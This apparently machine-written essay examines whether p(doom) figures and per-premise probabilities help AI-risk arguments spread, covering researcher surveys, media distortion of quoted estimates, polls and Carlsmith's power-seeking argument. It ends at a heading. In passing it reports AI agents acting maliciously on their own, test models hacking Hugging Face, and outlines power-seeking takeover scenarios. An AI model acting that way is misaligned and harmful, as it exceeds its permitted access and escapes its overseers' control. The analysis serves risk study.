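# Do probability estimates help arguments about AI risk to spread?

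## What are the numbers, and what counts as an argument spreading?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People differ on the exact outcome and time span they mean. AI safety researchers were early users of the term, and since 2023 journalists, company founders and public officials have exchanged figures too. Some writers also give a probability for each step of their argument, or a date by which they expect AI to reach a certain level of ability.

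People who favor probability estimates think they make warnings about AI clearer. Isaac King argued in the LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that the term harms the cause of people who worry about AI. To judge this dispute, we need to know what the numbers mean and what counts as an argument spreading.

### Probability without a count

In 1662 John Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay on the problems with p(doom), opens with Graunt as a contrast, because anyone with the same records could redo his calculation. His figure is a frequency, the number of cases of one kind divided by the number of all cases. P(doom) can't be calculated this way because there are no records of AI catastrophes to count.

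A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone expects an event, and it doesn't require a record of past cases. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* uses the example of a sports match. Suppose you think team A has a 20% chance of winning, though the two teams have never met. Fair odds for a bet against A are then 4 to 1, meaning you risk £4 to win £1, because your expected gain is 0.8 × £1 − 0.2 × £4 = £0. The odds at which you stop being willing to bet show how strongly you believe A will lose.

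In such estimates, the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 1, and a narrow outcome can never be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Two well-informed people may follow these rules and still give very different numbers. If someone makes many forecasts, an observer can check whether the things they rated at 20% happen about a fifth of the time. A one-off catastrophe allows no such check, which is why critics often call the figures guesses. The argument for using numbers anyway is that words hide disagreement. Two people may both call themselves "optimistic" about AI when one puts p(doom) below 1% and the other below 20%.

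A p(doom) figure sums up a person's whole view of the future in one number. A premise probability is the chance that one step of an argument holds, given that the earlier steps do. Someone might argue that powerful AI will arrive (0.5), that it will then seek power against its makers' wishes (0.4), and that it will succeed (0.5). Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10% for the whole argument. Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* is a well-known argument built this way. A timeline median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI milestone will have been reached. It is not a claim about harm, though people often take it as one.

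### One set of beliefs, six figures

Nadia, an invented researcher, thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, is 50% likely to arrive by 2050 and 80% likely by 2100. If it arrives, she thinks there is a 30% chance that humans permanently lose control of their future, including a 10% chance that they go extinct. To keep the sums simple, we assume that only AGI could cause these outcomes and that they would follow soon after it arrives.

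| What Nadia means by "doom" | By 2050 | By 2100 | If AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Loss of control, including extinction | 15% | 24% | 30% |

Her timeline median is 2050, and her premise probabilities are 50% (or 80%) for arrival and 30% (or 10%) for what follows. If a journalist asks for her p(doom), she can truthfully answer 5% or 30%. Someone who heard the low figure one day and the high one the next would probably conclude that she had become much more pessimistic.

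Real speakers can also have several estimates that could each pass for their p(doom). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, published a set of estimates in April 2023, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks down. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI being built, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future in those ten years.

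King's post separates four readings of the term by time span and condition: AI kills us within 5–10 years, AI kills us within 80–200 years, we die shortly after AGI arrives, and we die shortly after superintelligence arrives. A reader's comment under the post shows that the term can also mislead when people have different outcomes in mind. In the commenter's invented exchange, Alice gives 90%, thinking of humans losing power. Bob gives 5%, thinking of extinction, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Both expect humans to lose power. They disagree about whether that would be acceptable, but the two figures make it look as if they disagree about how likely it is.

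Published definitions differ in the same way. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* asks whether a superintelligence will kill all humans in the coming decades. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer for the news site Axios, notes that some people also count the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers to pick the mildest scenario they would still call doom, and pointed out that many people who care chiefly about the long-term future would include one in which AI takes over while human welfare rises fast. Someone with that view can expect everybody to be rich and still have a very high p(doom). Separate figures for each outcome would be clearer and would also help in choosing countermeasures, since extinction and loss of power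 plausibly call for different ones, as *Taboo P(doom)* points out.

Two further conditions usually go unstated. The first is what people do about the danger. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* objected that p(doom) treats the risk like a constant of physics, when effective regulation could reduce it a good deal. Christiano's estimates support this point, since he gave 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and something like 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. The second is whose judgement the number reflects. In June 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10–20% after taking other people's views into account.

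### From a LessWrong comment to a household figure

The term p(doom) seems to have begun with the programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic who used it in a LessWrong comment of May 2009 about the end of the world in general. He wondered why p(doom) had "apparently been so consistently overestimated", and one of his guesses was attention-seeking. He wrote that people took notice when the astronomer Martin Rees mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*.

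For years the term "p(doom)" was an in-joke among rationalists, the community around LessWrong that tries to reason in explicit probabilities. Estimates of AI risk were already circulating. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a range of 5% to 50% on LessWrong in 2011. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of "a severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1–10%, according to a comment on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

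The philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. He estimated a one in ten chance that unaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with human values) would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years, and a one in six chance of such a catastrophe from all sources combined. He started from what he took to be the experts' overall view, a chance of about one in two that AI agents would outperform humans at almost every task within the century. Dividing one in ten by one in two gives an implied risk of about one in five if such agents arrive.

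Ord wanted readers to take his estimate of one in ten as the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". These caveats mean nearly the same thing, because the halfway point between powers of ten on a logarithmic scale is √10, or about 3.2. One in ten therefore stands for anything from about 3% to 30%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum writer who posts as MichaelA found even that surprisingly precise, and added that the book does not make clear which dangers the figure covers. I would call this second problem more serious if outsiders could settle it.

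Ord's one-in-ten estimate might cover only AI systems that ignore their operators' wishes, or also systems that obey a malicious operator or that try to help but make mistakes. If he meant only some of these, he would put the total risk from AI above one in ten. AI has also changed since he made the estimate. About four years after *The Precipice*, Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* that language models had displaced the game-playing agents he had in mind when he wrote the book, and that a race between a few laboratories had become a race between the largest companies on Earth.

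The term became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honoured researchers, began to warn publicly of AI's dangers. That December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) introduced it as a term "sweeping the tech world". The figures below come from the years since 2020.

| Speaker | Date | Figure | What the speaker meant |
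|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity, which he rated less likely than an asteroid doing so |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | March 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | August 2025 | 12% | Doom at any date; he gave at least 9% for extinction by 2050 |
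| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | 10–20% | His view after weighing other people's opinions |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | about 20% | That AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | That things go "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
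| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | by September 2025 | 99.9% | Doom within 100 years |

The rows measure different things. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list a dozen such estimates and warn that many come without a time span and that "doom" changes meaning between them. They also distinguish a catastrophe, which may affect a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, from an existential catastrophe, which does not. Bengio's wording could fit either. The speakers are included because somebody quoted them, so they are not a representative sample of their profession. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years was 14.4%, and the median was 5%.

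### Noticed, repeated, believed, acted on

The spread of an argument, or its uptake, has four levels. People notice an argument when they give it some attention, which shows up in views, searches and replies. They repeat it when they pass it on in an article, in a speech or over dinner. They believe it when it changes their estimate of the danger or their opinion of what should happen. They act on it when they do something they would not otherwise have done, such as changing jobs, giving money, drafting a law or delaying a product.

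An argument can reach one level and stop there. The Business Insider writer repeated the term p(doom) to a large audience and accepted Christiano's 10–20% chance of AI killing most humans in exchange for help with email. The writer's own p(doom) was "maybe 0.05", which could mean 5% or, because the article describes the figure as a score out of 100, one chance in 2,000. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named their record label p(doom) Records, which spread the term without the reasoning. People can also act on an argument without believing it strongly. Ord held that a sceptic who put the risk at one in 100 should still treat it as a key global priority, so a minister might fund safety research while thinking Ord's estimate ten times too high.

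### Why a famous number may have done nothing

Tyler's remark doesn't account for Rees's position as Britain's Astronomer Royal or for his book's subject, the possible end of civilisation. People might have paid just as much attention if he had written "a serious chance".

Comparing average views can make probability estimates seem to help posts spread when they don't. In an invented example, ten famous people and ten unknown people each post a warning about AI. Each famous person's post gets 100,000 views and each unknown person's gets 1,000, whether or not it includes an estimate. Eight of the famous people give an estimate, because interviewers have asked them for one, but only two of the unknown people do. Posts with an estimate then average 80,200 views, almost four times the 20,800 average for posts without one, only because more of them come from famous people.

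Experts are asked for their p(doom) because they are already famous. Hinton and Bengio were eminent long before anyone asked for theirs, and Hinton repeated his 10–20% in August 2026 when CNN asked. Estimates that no one picked up are hard to find later, so a collection of well-known estimates includes only the ones that spread.

Timing and news also make it hard to tell whether a number helped an argument spread. In September 2026, warnings from Anthropic researchers, including a post that put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, drew wide coverage. The warnings came from inside a leading AI company, soon after reports of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. Scribner's article on the episode quotes another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who wrote, without giving a figure, that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". The number could explain the attention,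 but who was speaking and what had just happened could explain it equally well. The same difficulty arises with 2023, when p(doom) became famous and hundreds of AI experts also signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that contained no probability.

To isolate the effect of a number, a researcher would have to show two randomly chosen groups the same message from the same author, with the figure in one version and words in the other. This is feasible for measuring effects on attention and belief, at least over a few minutes. Researchers can't randomly assign parliaments, so the evidence about action has to be indirect. They can check whether the people who acted cited the figure, and whether those people were already moving toward action before they saw it.

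## How often are the numbers quoted, and what happens to them on the way?

Quotations of the estimates are hard to count. Journalists often report an estimate without using the term p(doom), so a search for the term misses those reports, while a search for "10%" also returns articles about pay rises and interest rates. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, gives one rough measure of attention. She writes in the project's *FAQ* on its methods that its first survey was the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017. The risk estimate was probably not the reason, since the paper's abstract dealt only with when AI would reach various abilities.

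A count would also treat accurate and garbled quotations alike. Following a single figure from its source is more revealing because it shows what people change when they pass it on. AI Impacts' surveys suit this because Grace has published the exact questions. A post that an Anthropic researcher wrote in September 2026 is suitable too, because anyone can compare the original with the coverage.

### What AI Impacts asked

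AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and released the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The first two surveys went to authors at two conferences, and the surveys since 2023 have covered six venues.

In 2023 nearly every respondent answered two questions about something like the end of humanity. The first was about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" from advanced AI. For the second, AI Impacts gave each person one of three versions at random:

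- the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species";
- the chance that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes that outcome;
- the first version again, but "within the next 100 years".

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 5% for extremely bad outcomes |
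| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% for extremely bad outcomes, 5% for extinction or disempowerment, 10% when loss of control is the cause |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | as in 2022, and 5% within 100 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% for extinction or disempowerment |

The version of the question that names loss of control describes a narrower outcome than the general version, because AI could ruin humanity in other ways too. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves, but the group's answers as a whole were inconsistent. Perhaps a stated cause makes the outcome easier to picture.

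*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Anyone quoting the survey can therefore accurately write either "over a third of AI researchers" or "half of AI researchers".

### Boarding the plane

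Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. In their 2023 talk *The A.I. Dilemma*, they said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they couldn't control AI. They asked their audience to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it thought there was a 10% chance of a crash that would kill everyone on board.

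Harris and Raskin's statement partly matches the 2022 survey, since a median of 10% means that half of the people who answered gave 10% or more. But 10% was the highest of that year's three medians, and only some of the 738 respondents saw the version of the question that produced it. Harris and Raskin also left out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so their statement mentions only extinction, although people might survive disempowerment.

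The plane analogy also implies that AI researchers know AI the way engineers know an aircraft. Aircraft engineers have test results and records of earlier crashes. AI Impacts' respondents spent about 15 minutes on a questionnaire about the whole future of AI, and a researcher who has published a conference paper hasn't necessarily worked on the AI systems that the analogy compares to the plane.

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most powerful AI, uses the same comparison with a different number. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, the group's leader asks whether you would take a test flight if airplane engineers thought there was a 14% chance of a crash. According to the article, AI researchers "on average" see a 14% chance of very bad outcomes, such as human extinction, once somebody builds a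 superintelligent AI. That wording resembles the survey's question on extremely bad outcomes, for which the median answer was 5%.

The difference between a mean and a median can account for the gap. Suppose nine engineers put the chance of a crash at 5% and a tenth puts it at 95%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 14%. The mean is defensible, because a passenger who picked one engineer at random and trusted them completely would face a 14% chance of crashing. But "engineers think there's a 14% chance" suggests that a typical engineer thinks so, and none of them does. The survey's question was also about machines that can outperform humans at every task, while the article describes an AI "vastly more intelligent than humans", which sounds more dangerous.

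When the 2023 results came out the following January, headlines quoted the median of 5%. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out disempowerment, as Harris and Raskin had. Its first sentence described an AI that becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity, which resembles the version of the question with a median of 10%. IFLScience called the 5% "the mean prediction", though the mean answer to that question was 16.2%. TIME's profile *Katja Grace* was more careful and kept both "at least 5%" and the similarly severe outcomes, so a magazine for general readers can print the longer wording.

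Other researchers have since reused the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, roughly ten times the researchers' median. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and asked people to pick a band instead of giving any number they liked, and the respondents had chosen to attend the event. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from 241 AI models from 33 developers. Someone who saw these results in separate headlines could easily think that the same kind of expert had answered the same question each time.

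### Is the survey's number any good?

The objections in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* are to the survey itself, not to how its results are used. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outdo humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey specified no mechanism for human extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior researchers ignore such invitations. Others pointed to money from effective altruism, a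 philanthropic movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

Dietterich's point about the assumption matters little for the headline figure. The median was 5% both for the question on extremely bad outcomes, which included that assumption, and for the general question about "future AI advances", which did not.

Grace gives a more detailed answer to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, which makes it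 hard to attribute the result to a committed minority. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs.

None of this shows what the other 85% would have said. Grace concedes that some bias from non-response probably remains, though some of it would make the risk figures too low, because people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average and gave higher figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Researchers who expect AI to become more capable could be either more or less afraid of it.

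Grace, who ran the survey, largely agrees with her critics about wording. She says that researchers' predictions are inconsistent and change with the framing of the question. She also says that the survey can't separate literal extinction from disempowerment, and that simplifying the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Gizmodo and the two speakers simplified it in this way.

Grace defends asking for guesses on two grounds. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about such outcomes, and even a rough median of 5% refutes that. Governments also have to bet on some guess about AI, whether or not they state it. Neither ground answers Van Erven's complaint, because a respondent who names no mechanism still gives a reader nothing to check. A 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues raises another challenge. They first showed people the odds of some rare events, such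 as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X", and got extinction estimates almost a million times lower. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated the result, and that the survey respondents who have thought hardest about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures than the rest.

### From 5% to 10%

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, covers the latest AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received responses from 2,052 people. It kept 1,580 after removing those it had invited by mistake. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, so the result can be reported as a doubling of researchers' fears.

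The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. The mix of respondents also changed. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. By the time the results appeared, the answers were more than 18 months old.

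Portfolio also cites a different study, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern. Only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because somebody can put that risk at 10% and still worry more about other things. But "researchers see a 10% chance of catastrophe" and "3% of researchers worry most about catastrophe" would leave readers with opposite impressions of the profession.

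Readers also can't infer from a higher estimate what researchers want done. In the same 2024 survey, 34% said they would feel most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and 34% chose slower development.

The writer Richard Hanania used the survey in September 2026 to argue that experts can't help an outsider. A quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and Hanania concluded that the field can't agree on anything. He quoted the spread of answers, while headlines quote the middle. The spread summarizes the researchers' views more accurately but is much harder to fit into a headline.

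### What Hubinger wrote

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He gave no percentage, but wrote that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act on human goals and values), replied that Coxon was right. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He later said he considered the risk from current models low.

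Three headlines led with Hubinger's figure: CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Maxwell's (2026) *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* The CBS article mentioned Coxon's resignation only after Hubinger's reply to it.

The two warnings were about the same danger and came from researchers at the same company, a day apart at most. Only Hubinger's gave a figure, but that may not be why editors preferred it. He still worked at Anthropic and led one of its safety teams, and editors might have preferred a current employee to one who was leaving. He had also written that AI "could kill all humans!", which would make a headline without any percentage. More people may still have read Coxon's post. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear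 AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, opens with Hubinger's odds but describes Coxon's resignation thread as the one that went viral.

Other editors used no number. The news site Semafor published *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) on 10 September. Its summary quotes Paul Christiano, who had published a detailed set of percentages in 2023 and now wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The Scripps news service ran *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), whose summary described AI exterminating humanity "within the decade". Axios also left the figure out of its headline. These articles are too few and too haphazardly collected to show which kind of headline was more common.

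### How the figure changed

Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower limit, which someone who believes 12% or 60% could write. Maxwell and the Los Angeles Times dropped "more than" from their headlines, which turned the limit into an estimate of 10%. Both gave the limit further down, Maxwell by quoting the post and the Los Angeles Times by writing "greater than". People who read only the headlines saw a lower and more exact claim than Hubinger had made.

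The time span shrank as well. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. The Los Angeles Times reports this correctly in the body of its article but writes "this decade" in the summary at the top. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger exactly, but a few paragraphs later gives the claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" probably caused some of this confusion, because the two posts spread together and the phrases are similar.

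If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would mean a risk of about 4.4% over the 4.3 years to the end of 2030 (1 − 0.9^0.43). Someone who says "10% by 2030" has therefore more than doubled the risk over that period. Hubinger didn't say how he would spread the risk over the decade, but a person who expects AI to grow more capable every year would put most of it near the end, which would make the error larger.

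Some outlets credited the estimate to the wrong person. L'Express, a French-language Canadian newspaper, reported that Coxon was convinced of a 10% chance within ten years, though his post contained no such figure. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presented the 10% as Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, but he had told the BBC only that it didn't seem unreasonable, and his own figure was 10–20%. The Los Angeles Times summary referred to "researchers at Anthropic" in the plural. A reader of several articles might therefore count two or three experts where there was one.

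Some coverage, including CBS News's, also left out the caveat about current models. Hubinger added it after his first post, so the CBS reporter may have finished too early to include it. The summary of Maxwell's article kept the caveat but applied the 10% to a future "without proper safeguards", a condition that was not in Hubinger's post and that made a large difference to Christiano's figures.

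Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, kept all of this in, which made its article longer and duller. It printed "greater than", gave the right decade, included the caveat about current models and explained that the figure was Hubinger's personal view, not a forecast by Anthropic.

NDTV altered a second figure in the same article. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. They judged that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. NDTV reported a single 10% chance that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. If the 18 risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. They surely aren't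 independent, since a cyberattack might also be a case of dangerous capabilities, but even if they overlapped completely, the chance would exceed 10%. So although the article was about an apocalypse, NDTV reported a much smaller risk than the experts did.

### Mythical numbers

Long before anyone estimated p(doom), people had noticed that figures can keep circulating without good evidence. In his 1971 essay *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, the American policy analyst Max Singer examined a common claim that heroin addicts in New York City stole between $2 billion and $5 billion worth of property a year. The arithmetic behind it looked reasonable. If 100,000 addicts each needed $30 a day, they needed about $1.1 billion a year, and because thieves sell stolen goods for about a quarter of their value, they had to steal about $4.4 billion worth. Singer then estimated the value of everything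 stolen in the city from homes, shops and people, by any thief, and the total was far lower. He thought $250 million was a better guess for what addicts stole. Officials and journalists had kept repeating the larger figure because it was a number, and nobody had made this simple check.

Peter Reuter, an economist who studies illegal markets, returned to the subject in 1984. He found that official figures on drug addiction and drug money were still unreliable, and suggested this was because many people gain from a high figure and hardly anyone gains from an accurate one.

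Shendruk makes a similar complaint about p(doom), writing that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and "adds a sense of authority to an otherwise wild claim". Both cases partly support her. The numbers were passed on more reliably than the words around them, and "10%" reached readers who never learned whose estimate it was, what period it covered, or that it was a minimum. For example, Shendruk's own article makes a mistake about 2030, although she wrote it to warn people about the figure.

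The comparison is imperfect because Singer could prove his number wrong by adding up thefts, while there is no such total for p(doom). A journalist can only check that a quoted estimate matches its source, which takes a minute for a post on X and perhaps an hour for the surveys.

Reuter's explanation fits badly too. If everybody who repeated the figures wanted them high, the errors would all exaggerate the danger. "By 2030" and PauseAI's mean make the danger look greater, but dropping "more than" and NDTV's treatment of the 18 risks make it look smaller. IFLScience also understated it, reporting a mean of 5% when the real mean was three times as high. Haste and the need for short sentences would explain these errors at least as well as a wish to alarm. The argument about AI also has people on both sides who would gladly expose an error that helped their opponents.

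### The polls that followed

Within days of the two posts, from 13 to 15 September, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. These add up to 63%, which the article rounds up to "about two-thirds". More people wanted to pause AI development (48%) than to continue it (31%). About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction mean what they say, and 26% called the warnings marketing. Public First asked the same questions in five other countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the results, puts the share who saw at least a moderate risk at 55% to 65% across the six countries.

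YouGov polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

It is hard to tell whether Hubinger's number frightened people, because there was other alarming news about AI at the time. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) notes that Public First was asking its questions just as several current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines. In July OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and other companies soon admitted to similar incidents. More than 1,300 AI company staff had signed a letter calling for tools to slow AI development deliberately. In the first half of September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far, and the head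 of Anthropic publicly called for a slower pace. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article on the return of the "doomers", mentions the 10% figure after the hack, the new model and the resignation.

Anthropic's name may have mattered as much as the estimate. To separate the two effects, a pollster would need people who had heard about the resignation and the hack but not the estimate, and there were probably few of them by mid-September.

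Earlier polls don't give a clear baseline either. In October 2025, according to SmarterArticles, YouGov found that 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI likely. That poll ended on 3 June 2026, three months before the posts. Public alarm can hardly have halved between the two polls, so most of the gap must come from differences in the questions and the people who answered them. September's 63% is a large rise from 27% but a modest one from 53%, and there may have been no rise at all, since Public First asked about a "moderate" risk and YouGov asked what was likely.

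At least one YouGov series goes back further. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that the share of concerned liberals has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of concerned conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%. The two readings are three years apart, so they don't show how much of the change came in September.

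The split between the parties is harder to explain by the number alone, since the figure was in the national news for everyone. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for the Economist, taken from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. By then President Trump had dismissed the warnings, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Voters may have followed politicians they already trusted, or liberals may have read more of the coverage in which the number appeared.

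## Does breaking a risk into premises with probabilities win a better hearing?

People who read about Hubinger's 10% in September 2026 could accept or reject it, but a single total didn't show them where they disagreed with him. An author can make the disagreement easier to locate by giving each step of the argument its own probability. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, thought rough numbers were better than phrases such as "significant risk" for conveying his guesses and for "facilitating productive disagreement". He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative.

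### Six steps to 5%

Carlsmith worries about AI systems with three properties, which he abbreviates as APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and they understand fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps hold, and all six must happen by 2070.

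| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
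| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for routes that skip a step, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to. The total leaves out deliberate misuse of AI and any disaster in which AI systems don't seek power.

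Modest changes to the premises' probabilities change the total a lot. If you raise every probability by ten points, stopping the last at 100%, the product is 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1, or about 13%. If you lower every one by ten points, it is 1.6%. Yet few people could explain why they believe something at 40% and not at 50%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

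In May 2022 he added a note to the report that his total had risen above 10%. He left the six probabilities as they were, so readers can't tell from the report which step he had changed his mind about. One clue is that he told a critic he had been thinking of raising the probability of full disempowerment, because a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage may be close to losing control altogether. To reach 10% by that change alone, he would have had to raise it from 40% to about 78%.

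### Where the reviewers parted

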